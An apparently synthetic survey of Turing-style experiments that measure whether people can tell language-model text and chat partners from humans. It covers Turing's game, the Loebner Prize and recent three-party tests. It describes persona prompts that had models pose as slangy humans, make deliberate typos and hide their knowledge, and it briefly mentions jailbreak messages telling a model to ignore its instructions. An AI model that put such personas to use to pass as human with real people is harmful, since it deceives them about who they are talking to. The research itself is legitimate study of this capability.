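# Turing-style experiments on whether people can identify language-model text

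## Turing's game and what a judging experiment measures

In a Turing-style experiment, people called judges read a text or chat with a hidden partner and decide whether a human or a machine is behind it. Today the machine is nearly always a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to predict which words come next, and that writes by making such predictions repeatedly. Researchers measure how often judges recognise machine text and how often they mistake a person for a machine. The experiments are named after the British mathematician Alan Turing, though most keep only part of the game he described.

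### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) decided that the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to work with and replaced it with a party game. A man and a woman sit in one room. An interrogator in another room knows them only as X and Y and must decide which is the man and which is the woman. The players' answers are typewritten, ideally sent by teleprinter, so that their voices don't identify them. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. When asked how long his hair is, he may reply that it is shingled and that the longest strands are about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth. Begging the interrogator to ignore the man doesn't help her, because he can type the same thing. Turing also calls the hidden players "witnesses", a term still used in live tests.

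Then a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between the man and the woman. If interrogators mix up the man and the woman in 30 games out of 100, a machine that also causes about 30 errors in 100 does as well as the man did. The standard is the error rate measured in the game with people, and Turing named no figure for it in advance.

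Turing was loose about the details of the game. In his first statement of it, the machine seems to play against the woman, but a later passage gives the other part to a man. Most later accounts ignore the players' sex and have the interrogator pick the human out of one human and one machine. This version is simpler, but it removes the man-woman error rate that Turing used as his yardstick. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes the resulting disagreement over scoring. Some writers keep Turing's original comparison, some require the machine to do better than chance at convincing the interrogator that it is the human, and some take their pass mark from a forecast Turing made elsewhere in the paper. Proudfoot adds that Turing did not specify how long a game should last or how many games to play.

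Turing considered running the experiment with the computers available in 1950. He wrote that one could use a number of interrogators and compile statistics on how often they made the right identification. He set the idea aside because he was asking about imaginable computers, and testing existing ones would have revealed little about those.

### How a forecast became a pass mark

Several pages after describing the game, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play it so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning.

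This is a modest prediction. An interrogator who guesses is right half the time, so one who is right 70% of the time can still often tell the machine from the person. Suppose the interrogator recognizes the machine in some fraction *k* of games and guesses in the rest. Then *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = 0.7, so *k* = 0.4. On that reading, Turing expected interrogators to still recognize the machine in four games out of ten.

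According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, the 70% figure and the time limit are adjustable settings of the test, and Turing fixed them only to make his prediction. His paper doesn't make 70% a threshold for thinking, and the test could be a good one even if his prediction about the year 2000 was badly wrong.

The longest-running Turing-test contest was the Loebner Prize, founded by Hugh Loebner and held from 1991 to 2019. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the first contest, where Shieber was a referee. Ten judges each typed to eight hidden partners, six programs and two people, for about seven minutes per partner. Each partner kept to one topic. The judges ranked the partners from least to most human and drew a line between those they took for machines and those they took for people. Joseph Weintraub's program won. Its topic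 was "whimsical conversation", which excused its stream of non sequiturs, and five of the ten judges took it for a person.

Loebner set a higher threshold than Turing's forecast. The International Herald Tribune (2001) reported that a program would need to fool half the judges in text to win the silver medal and $25,000, and would also need to look and sound like a person to win the gold medal and $100,000. No program won either medal. But by the 2008 contest, TechNewsWorld gave 30% of judges as the threshold for passing the Turing test, and described Elbot, a program that had convinced a quarter of the panel, as very close.

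In June 2014 the University of Reading announced in a press release, *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), that a program had passed the Turing test for the first time. The program, Eugene Goostman, posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine. According to the release, a computer passes if people mistake it for a human more than 30% of the time in five-minute keyboard conversations, and Goostman convinced 33% of 30 judges that it was human.

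Warwick and Shah organised the event at the Royal Society in London, and the details they later published in *Can machines think?* (2015) do not support the announcement. In each round a judge typed for five minutes to a person and a program side by side on a split screen, then marked each one as human, machine or unsure. Each of the 30 judges talked to Goostman once. Twenty marked it as a machine, six as human and four as unsure, so 20% took it for a person. Warwick and Shah reached 33% by counting every verdict other than "machine" as a failure to identify it correctly. They also noted that 13 judges, or 43%, failed if a judge has to identify both partners correctly. Turing did not specify a scoring rule, so the same 30 tests can give 20%, 33% or 43%.

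Thirty verdicts are also too few to support a claim about the average interrogator. If 10 of 30 judges fail to identify a program, the usual 95% interval for the true rate runs from roughly 19% to 51%. A larger sample would not have supported the claim either, because Turing's criterion compares a machine with a human deceiver, and the 2014 event had no human deceivers. The organisers tested his forecast instead, fourteen years after the date he gave.

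### From "can machines think?" to "can people tell?"

Turing's game already measured the interrogator's judgment rather than the machine itself. For decades afterwards, people still argued mainly about whether passing would show that a machine thinks. The University of Reading press release hails a milestone in artificial intelligence, but it also describes the experiment as an investigation of whether people can detect if they are talking to machines.

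Rapaport (2026) holds in *Has AI Succeeded?* that there is no single Turing Test, only various Turing-like tests, and that what intelligence really is matters less than whether people take a machine to be intelligent. In his view, many people now act as judges without knowing it, for instance when they accept the AI-written summary above their search results as they would accept an answer from a well-informed person.

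Now that language models have passed live versions of the game, how well people judge has become at least as interesting as how well the models imitate people. A teacher with a suspicious essay, for example, wants to know who wrote it, not whether the writer thinks.

In the early 1970s, Kenneth Colby and colleagues gave psychiatrists transcripts of conversations with paranoid patients and with PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient, and asked them to pick out the program. The psychiatrists did no better than chance. Shieber attributes this to the choice of patient, since unresponsive answers and non sequiturs are typical of paranoia and the program's failures therefore passed for symptoms. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum mocked the study with a model of a patient who never replies, which runs on a typewriter with no computer attached. The result is poor evidence that PARRY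 reasoned like a patient, but it is reasonable evidence that the psychiatrists could not tell the program from patients by reading those transcripts.

### The parts of an experiment

Any experiment of this kind needs sources, judges, a question, a true answer for each item, a mix of human and machine items, and a score, and each can affect the result.

The sources in a judging experiment are a particular program under particular instructions and a particular set of people. The people are easy to overlook, but a dull human makes the program beside them look better. In Turing's game, the woman works hard to help the interrogator. Warwick and Shah asked their hidden humans only to be themselves without revealing who they were, and did not pay them. The humans' conversations were on average much shorter than the machines', and the organisers found several of them dull.

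Judges also differ in expertise. The 1991 judges answered a newspaper advertisement and had no special expertise in computer science, and Shieber reports that experts could easily tell the programs from the people. Twenty years later the programs fooled none of the four judges, including a professor of artificial intelligence, according to the University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize* (2011). They did not fool a junior panel of four school pupils either, so expertise may not explain the 2011 result.

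An experiment can use a forced choice, in which the judge sees one human source and one machine source and must say which is which, or it can ask the judge to label each item separately. Separate labels let a judge give both sources the same label. In Goostman's 30 tests, four judges marked both partners as human and two marked both as machines, although the organisers had told them that every pair contained one human and one machine.

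The experimenter has to know whether a person or a model wrote each text and keep this from the judge. The experimenter can easily know this when a volunteer types the text in another room, but it is harder with text from the web, because its human author may have had help from a model.

The mix and the score belong together. Suppose a judge reads ten machine texts and ten human texts in random order and gives these invented verdicts:

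| | Judge answers "machine" | Judge answers "human" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine texts | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Human texts | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the true source, here (7 + 6)/20, or 65%. The hit rate is the share of machine texts that the judge labels as machine-written, here 7/10, or 70%. The false alarm rate is the share of human texts that the judge labels as machine-written, here 4/10, or 40%. If a teacher is judging student essays, the false alarm rate is the share of honest students who are wrongly accused.

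A judge who cannot tell the sources apart answers "machine" equally often, on average, for both kinds of text, so the hit rate *H* equals the false alarm rate *F*. When the two kinds are equally common, accuracy is ½ + (*H* − *F*)/2, so the chance baseline is 50%. This is the expected accuracy of a judge who tosses a coin, and also of one who always answers "machine" and so gets every machine text right and every human text wrong. A judge whose accuracy is reliably well below 50% has noticed a real difference between the sources but attached the wrong labels to it.

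The baseline depends on the base rate, the share of machine texts in the mix. In the 1991 contest, 60 of the 80 verdicts concerned programs. The judges took a program for a human eight times and, by Shieber's count, a human for a program three times (the organiser counted two). Their accuracy was therefore 69/80, or 86%, only 11 points above the 75% they would have scored by answering "machine" every time. The hit rate of 87% and the false alarm rate of 15% give a better picture of how well they did.

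Twenty of the 30 judges correctly identified Goostman as a machine, a hit rate of 67%, close to that of the invented judge in the table. But only five of the 30 called the person on the other half of the screen a machine, a false alarm rate of 17%. The announcement was based on the hit rate alone. Together, the two rates show that the judges were telling Goostman from people fairly well.

Turing saw that a habit of giving one answer could distort such figures. In the BBC radio discussion *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952), he described a version in which members of a jury each question one hidden partner, sometimes a machine and sometimes a real man. Proudfoot recounts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that Turing worried jurors might say "machine" every time, without proper thought, to avoid the embarrassment of being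 fooled by one. Such a juror would have a perfect hit rate without any skill at telling machines from people, so researchers try to measure sensitivity, the ability to separate the sources, apart from response bias, the tendency to favour one answer.

A panel's results raise three questions: whether the judges are right, whether they agree with one another, and whether either result shows what a detector (software that sorts text into human and machine) could do. Accuracy and its baseline address the first. Researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called Fleiss' kappa, which can be high even when the judges are wrong. Three of the 1991 judges mistook the same woman, a Shakespeare enthusiast, for a computer, at least one of them because no human would know so much about him. When a panel scores 50%, its members have failed to use whatever differences the texts contain, but a program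 might still be able to use them.

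## Live conversations: judges who question an unseen partner

In a live test, the judge, or interrogator, chats with a hidden witness. The judge can ask whatever seems likely to trip up a machine and follow up on odd answers, rather than relying on differences that happen to appear in a text.

Researchers run live tests in two main forms. In a two-party test, the interrogator talks to one witness and decides whether that witness is a human or a machine. In a three-party test, the interrogator talks to one human and one machine in the same round and picks the human. The two-party test is easier to run, but its results are easier to misread.

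### One witness: human or machine?

The largest of these tests was an online game, *Human or Not?*, which more than 1.5 million people played in its first month (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023). Each player chatted for two minutes with either another player or a bot and then guessed which it was. Players had 20 seconds to write each message, with a limit of 100 characters, so each side usually sent four or five. AI21 Labs, which made the game, ran the bots on several language models, including GPT-4 and its own Jurassic-2, and wrote a character for each bot. One was Maria, a witty 42-year-old production worker from Rio de Janeiro who never uses capital letters and is bad at math. The company also gave bots local news and weather, slowed their replies to human typing speed, and programmed some to leave the chat if a player offended them.

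Players guessed right in 68% of games. They guessed "bot" in 60% of games with a bot and 27% of games with a person, so they could tell the two apart to some extent.

The overall accuracy of 68% is only about six points higher than a player would have scored by answering "human" every time. For accuracies of 60% with bots and 73% with humans to average 68%, bots must have been the partner in only about 38% of games, so always answering "human" would have been right about 62% of the time. Jannai and colleagues also write that players faced an AI at least half the time, which doesn't fit their own percentages. They compare the 68% to Turing's 70% forecast, though they note that Turing allowed five minutes rather than two. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) describes the game as a very simple version of the test, in which people do badly.

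The players' behavior also made the result harder to interpret. Many pretended to be bots for fun, and variants of "As an AI language model" were among the most common phrases in human messages. Partners still recognized players who used such phrases as human 75% of the time, about as often as they recognized other players. The players who fooled the most partners had copied lines that real bots had sent them in earlier games.

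Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, ran a much smaller test with tighter controls. They recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. A fifth of them served as human witnesses, and each of the others questioned one witness for up to five minutes. The witness was a person, GPT-4, the older model GPT-3.5, or ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. Each type of witness appeared in about 100 games.

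Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 54% of its games, GPT-3.5 in 50% and ELIZA in 22%. Under the analysis plan that Jones and Bergen published in advance, GPT-4 would pass if its rate did not differ significantly from 50% and ELIZA's was clearly below 50%. Both conditions were met, which is why the paper is titled "People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test".

Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 54% of games, but that figure means little without the rate for real humans, which was only 67%. GPT-4 would have matched real people if interrogators had accepted 54% of them, and fallen far short if they had accepted 95%. Interrogators who can't tell people from models accept both equally often, but that rate need not be 50%. A suspicious group might accept 30% of each, and a trusting one 80%.

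Jones and Bergen found that interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people to be human 67% of the time, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017). Interrogators therefore called GPT-4 a machine 46% of the time and real people machines 33% of the time. With equal numbers of each, they would be right about 56% of the time, so they did distinguish GPT-4 from people, but not very well.

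The mix of witnesses is a further problem. Three quarters of the interrogators faced a machine, but all were told only that their partner would be a human or an AI, at random. Averaged over the four kinds of witness, interrogators answered "human" 48% of the time, as one would expect from people who think the odds are even. If they had known that three in four partners were machines, they would presumably have answered "machine" more often, and GPT-4's 54% would have been lower even though the model was the same.

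*Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) reports a later two-party test of GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model. In 616 games, 111 undergraduates were right 71% of the time about people and 60% of the time about machines, which included ELIZA. Interrogators in the three experiments recognized real people 73%, 67% and 71% of the time, so about three in ten real people failed a two-party Turing test. Jones and Bergen suspect that this share grows as people come to expect more of AI, because it becomes easier to mistake an odd or dull human for a good machine.

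Language models have also acted as judges, and they did worse than people on Rathi and colleagues' transcripts and on spoken dialogues. For the spoken dialogues, *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports 73% accuracy for people and an average of 45% for nine models.

### Two witnesses: which one is human?

A three-party test removes most of these difficulties. The interrogator must pick one of the two witnesses as the human, so a suspicious one can't answer "machine" for both. The machine's win rate is the share of rounds in which the interrogator picks it as the human. A machine that behaves exactly as a person would should have a win rate of 50%, however trusting or suspicious the interrogator is. Every round includes a human witness for comparison, so the win rate can be interpreted without a separate human pass rate.

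Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, give two further reasons to expect the three-party test to be harder for the machine. The interrogator can compare it directly with a real person instead of with a mental picture of how people behave, and also knows that exactly one witness in each round is a machine. Jones and Bergen conclude that a model that does well in a two-party test might be easily mistaken for a human, while one that is picked as the human in half its three-party rounds is indistinguishable from a human.

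A drawback of the three-party test is that the machine's score depends on how human the person beside it seems, which Jones and Bergen had earlier given as a reason for using two parties. The philosopher Marco Giunti argues in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test* (2025) that both formats are valid and that each has its own consequences for method.

For the 2026 experiment, Jones and Bergen first recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and then repeated the study with 158 people from Prolific. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness. The interrogator saw two chats on a split screen, one with a person and one with a machine, and sent the first message in each. Neither witness could see the other's chat. After at most five minutes the interrogator picked the human, rated their confidence and typed a reason. Nobody learned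 the right answer between rounds.

The machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and ELIZA. The three language models received a short prompt saying that they were about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. The prompt also contained the game's rules, a description of the screen, recent news, and things other participants would know, such as the pay or the current course schedule. Jones and Bergen called this the no-persona prompt. In some rounds they also gave GPT-4.5 and LLaMa a persona prompt, which told the model to act like a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

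Each interrogator questioned four machines, one per round: GPT-4.5 with the persona, LLaMa with the persona, one of those two models without it, and either ELIZA or GPT-4o. The study included ELIZA to check that the interrogators were trying. If they were choosing at random, every machine would win about half its rounds, so a score near 50% could mean either a convincing machine or inattentive interrogators. An ELIZA score well below 50% rules out random choices.

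The experiment produced 1,023 games. The table lists each machine's wins and total games, with the win rate in brackets. The last column pools the two groups.

| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 74 of 107 (69%) | 111 of 147 (76%) | 185 of 254 (72.8%) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 49 of 108 (45%) | 90 of 139 (65%) | 139 of 247 (56.3%) |
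| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 14 of 53 (26%) | 33 of 70 (47%) | 47 of 123 (38.2%) |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 18 of 65 (28%) | 32 of 76 (42%) | 50 of 141 (35.5%) |
| ELIZA | 11 of 60 (18%) | 20 of 73 (27%) | 31 of 133 (23.3%) |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 9 of 54 (17%) | 18 of 71 (25%) | 27 of 125 (21.6%) |

When interrogators questioned a real person and GPT-4.5 prompted to adopt a persona, they judged GPT-4.5 to be the human almost three times out of four. They picked ELIZA less than a quarter of the time, so most of them were paying attention. A few interrogators chose ELIZA because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI.

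Identifying ELIZA, however, shows only that interrogators could spot a sixty-year-old program. The rounds without a persona are a better test of whether they could spot a modern language model. The undergraduates identified GPT-4.5 and LLaMa in 73% of those rounds, but GPT-4.5 still fooled them when it had the persona.

The evidence that LLaMa passed is weaker than the evidence for GPT-4.5. LLaMa won 45% of its rounds among undergraduates, which Jones and Bergen count as a pass because it is not significantly below 50%. With only 108 games, that is weak evidence. GPT-4.5 was significantly above 50% in both groups, so its result doesn't depend on a failure to find a difference.

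*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* argues that, by the logic of the test, a machine's best possible score is 50%, because a perfect copy of a person can only tie with a person. On that view, GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% was too high, and anyone who reversed the interrogators' verdicts would have identified the machine 73% of the time.

Jones and Bergen answer that people also differ in how human they seem. If two real people competed as witnesses, the more likable or expressive one might win most rounds, and nobody would conclude that the winner wasn't human. In their account, the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person, and a machine can fit that idea better than most people do. This seems to explain why interrogators chose GPT-4.5, but it also means that "indistinguishable" is the wrong word for a model that wins 73% of the time.

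The undergraduates did better than the Prolific workers against every machine. Jones and Bergen suggest that they may have benefited from questioning fellow students, whom they could ask about campus lunch spots or the latest slang. The full transcripts are public, and *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reuses 557 pairs of them to test language models as judges.

### Does more time help?

Five minutes was arguably too short to give the interrogators a chance, so Jones and Bergen ran a third study with 205 new Prolific participants, in which every game lasted the full 15 minutes. The median chat had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before. Because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, Jones and Bergen replaced it with GPT-5. They gave the persona prompt to GPT-5 and LLaMa, and kept ELIZA as the check.

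GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59%), LLaMa 84 of 151 (56%) and ELIZA 16 of 95 (17%). GPT-5's rate was marginally above chance, and LLaMa's did not differ significantly from chance. Interrogators still could not identify the human when they had three times as long.

Longer conversations may have helped interrogators a little. GPT-5's 59% win rate is well below the 76% that GPT-4.5 reached with Prolific workers, but the models differ, so the drop can't be attributed to the extra time. LLaMa allows a fairer comparison because the model, persona and recruiting site stayed the same. Its win rate fell from 65% to 56%, though a drop of that size could be chance. In the five-minute games, interrogators were also more often right about LLaMa when the conversation ran longer. Jones and Bergen think that tests lasting an hour or more might be more demanding.

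### The questions people ask

Most modern interrogators make small talk, whereas Turing imagined them asking about chess, arithmetic and poetry. Interrogators asked about the witness's day, job or other personal details in 61% of the 2026 three-party games, and about feelings, opinions, humor or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

Language models handle small talk well. In *Human or Not?*, players identified bots at the usual rate of about 60% in the 650,000 conversations about personal relationships and the 400,000 about opinions and preferences. The bots could answer questions on these topics from life stories made up in advance.

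Players caught bots 60% of the time overall, but less often in some kinds of conversation. Many players believed that typos proved their partner was human, but AI21 Labs had instructed its bots to make typos. In 26,000 conversations in which a player commented on spelling, the player caught the bot only 55% of the time. Players caught bots that swore just 52% of the time. When players talked about social media trends, they recognized people 80% of the time, up from 73% overall, but caught bots only 55% of the time. These players were more willing to answer "human" but hardly any better at telling people from bots.

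Asking for something an AI would normally refuse, such as help with something illegal, worked somewhat better. Players who did this caught bots 65% of the time, and their human partners recognized them as human 85% of the time. Of the topics Jannai and colleagues report, geopolitical conflicts had the highest catch rate, 68%, although only 2,500 conversations were about them.

In the 2026 games, the most accurate interrogators were those who said something bizarre, such as nonsense words, or who tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions, for example by telling it to ignore them. Few people did either. Jones and Bergen are cautious about the cause, since the tactics themselves may work or the people who think of them may be better interrogators. All of these figures have the same weakness, because nobody assigned questions to interrogators at random. In the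 2024 study, interrogators who accused the witness of being an AI were right 80% of the time, but many of them had probably made up their minds before they said so.

Good questions also become less effective over time. In 2024, judges who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time, well above average. In 2026, this was among the least effective strategies. Jones and Bergen point out that training data contain a lot of writing about love or the feeling of wind on your face, so a model can easily produce more of it.

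Interrogators most often cited writing style as the reason for their verdicts (27% in 2026), and some could only say that a witness felt right. The most accurate verdicts were based on how a witness handled questions or on a witness not knowing something. Interrogators in 1950 would not have expected ignorance to suggest a human, but a machine now has to hide how much it knows to pass as one.

Jones and Bergen did not find, in 2024 or in 2026, that people who knew more about language models or used them more often were better interrogators.

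### The persona prompt

The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 35% to 73% and LLaMa's from 38% to 56%. Without it, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA. The higher win rates may therefore reflect the prompt writers' skill as much as the models' ability.

Jones and Bergen had been working on such prompts for years. In an early public version of the game, described in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they tried many instructions, and the best one won 49.7% of 855 games. They revised it after reading transcripts and used the new version in the 2024 study. The revised prompt casts the model as a young and slightly sassy Prolific worker who types in lowercase, makes spelling mistakes, is bad at math, answers in a word or two, and isn't really trying to convince anyone. It forbids dated slang such as "chilling" and warns against overusing other slang.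 For the 2026 study, they compared five prompts on seven models in a preliminary study and kept the combinations that performed best.

Prompt wording also affects how human other models seem. In a study by Rathi and colleagues, people who read transcripts of GPT-4o's chats judged it human 84% of the time when it was prompted to write informally and with misspellings, 64% when prompted to be sarcastic, and 30% when prompted only to seem human.

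Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some form of instruction. ELIZA also follows rules that a person wrote, and a language model with no prompt would fail trivially, because it would admit to being an AI. They add that developers could train the same behavior into a model so that it needed no prompt, and that this would hardly change what the experiment shows. They answer the charge that slang and typos are superficial tricks by noting that a machine in a three-party test has to seem more human than the actual person beside it about half the time. They argue that such tricks can't be enough to achieve this, although superficial mistakes can make a machine lose.

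They concede that even though the no-persona prompt explained the game and the task to the models, the models couldn't work out for themselves how to seem human.

The reply is convincing about whether someone could use these models to deceive people, because a would-be deceiver can write a persona in five minutes. It is less convincing about how the models compare with people, because the human witnesses had no coaching and nobody had picked them from a larger pool for being the most persuasive. Jones and Bergen themselves wonder whether people would have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

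### Earlier tests in which people caught the machine

Jones and Bergen cite two earlier three-party tests with older models, one by Restrepo Echavarría and one by Temtsin and colleagues. Interrogators in these tests correctly identified the machine about 90% of the time or more.

Restrepo Echavarría ran ten tests of ChatGPT-4, each with a different interrogator and human witness. Nine of the ten interrogators identified the machine. Random guessing would do at least that well only about 1% of the time, so this was probably not luck, though ten tests are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. When he asked the interrogators how they had known, they said that the machine's answers were more intelligent than the person's.

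Temtsin and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo and followed Turing's paper more closely than the other studies described here. They set no time limit, and they also ran Turing's man-woman game to measure how often judges guess wrong, the rate he used as his benchmark. All but one of their participants identified the model, and they concluded that claims of machines passing the test were unsupported.

Giunti argues that Restrepo Echavarría's criteria were too rigid and the data too limited to show that ChatGPT-4 fails the Turing test, and that Restrepo Echavarría was wrong to say that nobody had previously run even a minimally serious one.

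These tests used older models and different time limits from the tests that models passed. Time is unlikely to be the main reason for the different results, because Jones and Bergen's models still passed for human after 15 minutes and, as the next test shows, a newer model has since done so with no limit. The model's instructions probably mattered a great deal. Restrepo Echavarría's interrogators caught a machine that seemed too clever, whereas the prompt in Jones and Bergen's two-party study of 2024 described the model as not very knowledgeable and bad at math. Without a persona, Jones and Bergen's GPT-4o lost 78% of its three-party rounds in 2026, a result fairly close to the earlier ones. No one has run the old and new models through the same test with the same prompts, so it remains unclear how much of the change came from better models and how much from better prompts.

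### A test in Finnish

All the passes so far were in English, and all the three-party ones relied on a persona that researchers had written. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) tested a model in Finnish, without a researcher-written persona. Segersven and Henttonen preregistered a prediction that a model would do worse in Finnish, which is much rarer in training data and whose everyday spoken form differs a lot from the written standard.

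Thirty-six people, recruited through Tampere University, completed the game in May 2026. Each typed questions to two hidden respondents, another participant and ChatGPT 5.2, while answering questions from someone else. After every pair of answers, judges chose which respondent they thought was human, rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and gave a reason. They had to do this at least three times before giving a final verdict. Games had no time limit and took 30 to 100 minutes.

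Judges always had to pick one respondent, but Segersven and Henttonen counted any pick with the lowest confidence as "undecided". They then scored the panel with an identification ratio:

(correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

The score is 1 if every verdict is correct, −1 if every verdict is incorrect and 0 if there are equally many of each. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 were incorrect and 3 were undecided, which gives 0.03. Of the 178 interim verdicts, 66 were correct, 70 were incorrect and 42 were undecided, which gives −0.02. The model passed, contrary to the prediction.

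The test had only 36 final verdicts, so it could easily have missed a modest ability to spot the machine. Segersven and Henttonen also sorted the judges' interim verdicts by the kind of clue the judge used. When judges relied on language, such as grammar, word choice or slang, they were wrong much more often than right, with a ratio of −0.35. The ratio was 0.14 when they relied on signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes, and 0.29 when they relied on what they knew about the technical limits of language models. The 0.29 figure rests on only 24 verdicts and fell just short of significance. The sorting involved some guesswork, since the two researchers initially disagreed on 39% of the verdicts.

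The overall score was near zero because some clues led judges to the right answer and others misled them, and the two roughly cancelled out. The judges did see differences between the respondents, so a 50% win rate, even in a three-party test, doesn't quite prove that a machine is indistinguishable from a person.

Colloquial Finnish was the least reliable clue. Judges cited it as a sign of a human author in 23 verdicts, of which 2 were correct, 15 were incorrect and 6 were undecided. In one round a judge asked what advice the respondents would give their 10-year-old selves. One answer was loosely written, with a missing comma and a colloquial verb form. The other recommended exercise and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge took the first answer to be the human's because of the comma and the verb. In earlier games in which people imitated members of other social groups, language had been the most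 reliable clue because outsiders got the local way of speaking slightly wrong, but ChatGPT 5.2 did not make those mistakes.

The Finnish test also bears on the argument about persona prompts. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it to write the prompt. Its prompt described a casual Finn between 18 and 35 who writes in incomplete sentences, forgets details and avoids lists, balanced arguments and constant friendliness. Jones and Bergen had found in 2026 that models couldn't infer how to seem human without detailed guidance, but here the model wrote that guidance itself when asked. The researchers did add one instruction, that each answer should be about as long as the human's, which removed a clue judges might otherwise have used.

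ChatGPT 5.2 was the most advanced model on the university's service at the time and is the newest named in any of these live tests, but stronger models have come out since.

### Other versions of the game

Some researchers have dropped the separate interrogator. *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) includes a design called the Turing Game, in which two people and one machine share a chat. The people win only if both identify the machine, so the rules reward them for cooperating and the machine for turning them against each other. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) reports on group discussions among 17 people and 19 language models in which everyone was both judge and respondent. The participants still mistook some models for people.

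Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, made the task harder for the machine. In their Personal Imitation Game, the interrogator personally knows one of the two hidden players, the target, and has to work out which one it is. The other is an impersonator. All three talk in one chat room for up to ten minutes about a set problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. The set problem keeps interrogators from asking things like what the target gave them for their last birthday.

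Identifying an unseen partner by asking questions is difficult even when no machine is involved. In ten groups of three people who knew each other well, interrogators identified the right person in 17 of 30 rounds, or 57%, which is not distinguishable from chance.

The team then built an impersonator of its lead author from Google's model Gemini 1.5 Pro. For each reply, the system searched 434,085 of his chat messages from about ten years and gave the model the most relevant excerpts, along with a personality test, notes on his writing style and a short autobiography. Twenty of his friends and colleagues played against it. In ten rounds, the machine and a friend both pretended to be him, and the interrogator chose the machine 7 times. In another twenty rounds, the machine played against the author himself, and the interrogator chose him 13 times.

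Neither result differs significantly from chance. With ten rounds, 7 wins are compatible with a true rate from 40% to 89%. Wellyanto and colleagues present the ordering (better than his friends, worse than the man himself) only as a hypothesis. Gemini 1.5 Pro is also an old model, and Google no longer offers the version they used.

The machine mostly erred by exaggerating the habits of the man it imitated. His friends noticed that it overused his emojis, opened three messages with "Yo bruh", and used one of his catchphrases too early in the conversation. One friend insulted its competence, got no reaction, and remarked that the real man would have pushed back.

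Nobody had told these interrogators that a machine was playing, so they had good reason to assume that the impostor they were looking for was human. When the researchers asked them afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, 6 of the 20 said they had suspected it.

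## Finished texts: judges who read and guess

Most people who wonder whether a machine wrote something cannot test the author by asking questions. A teacher or an editor usually has only the text to go on, and experiments with finished texts put judges in the same position.

Judges reading finished texts cannot use the tactics that worked best in live games, but researchers have more control over the experiment. Any number of judges can read the same passage, whereas a live chat happens only once. Researchers can also fix the length and subject in advance and pair each human passage with a machine version. These choices can make the task much easier or much harder, which is one reason published results disagree.

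### What the judge has to decide

In the simplest design, the judge reads one text at a time and answers "human" or "machine". This measures how people judge a text on its own, as they normally encounter it. One weakness, shared with the two-party live test, is that a judge can give the same answer every time.

A graded scale also records how sure the judge is. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, gave judges four options: definitely human-written, possibly human-written, possibly machine-generated and definitely machine-generated. Judges who chose "definitely human-written" had to explain why, and the others had to say what would make the text seem more human. The 780 judges were untrained people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each rated five passages of one kind (stories, news articles or recipes), some by people and the rest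 by one of two OpenAI models, GPT-2 or its successor GPT-3.

Judges in the GPT-2 group were right 57.9% of the time, significantly better than chance, while those in the GPT-3 group were right 49.9% of the time. Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62% to 48%. But the judges' certainty, which a yes/no question would not have measured, hardly changed. In both groups, about half of all answers were "definitely" human or "definitely" machine.

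Judges in the GPT-3 group answered "human" about two thirds of the time, although GPT-3 had written half the texts, and they identified little more than a third of its texts. Many underestimated what a model could write. One thought a person had written GPT-3's story about a pirate, reasoning that a machine wouldn't understand a pirate wanting to be at home with his wife and son. Clark and colleagues sorted 150 explanations and found nearly twice as many comments about form, such as spelling and style, as about content. Judges cited the same features, including spelling errors and formality, as evidence for opposite verdicts, and their agreement with one another was close to zero. Short training sessions raised accuracy to 55% at best.

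GPT-3 is now a very old model, and it wrote these passages by continuing from three sample texts, with no instruction to seem human. Untrained readers were therefore already guessing in 2021, so their accuracy on short passages is a poor measure of how much models have improved since.

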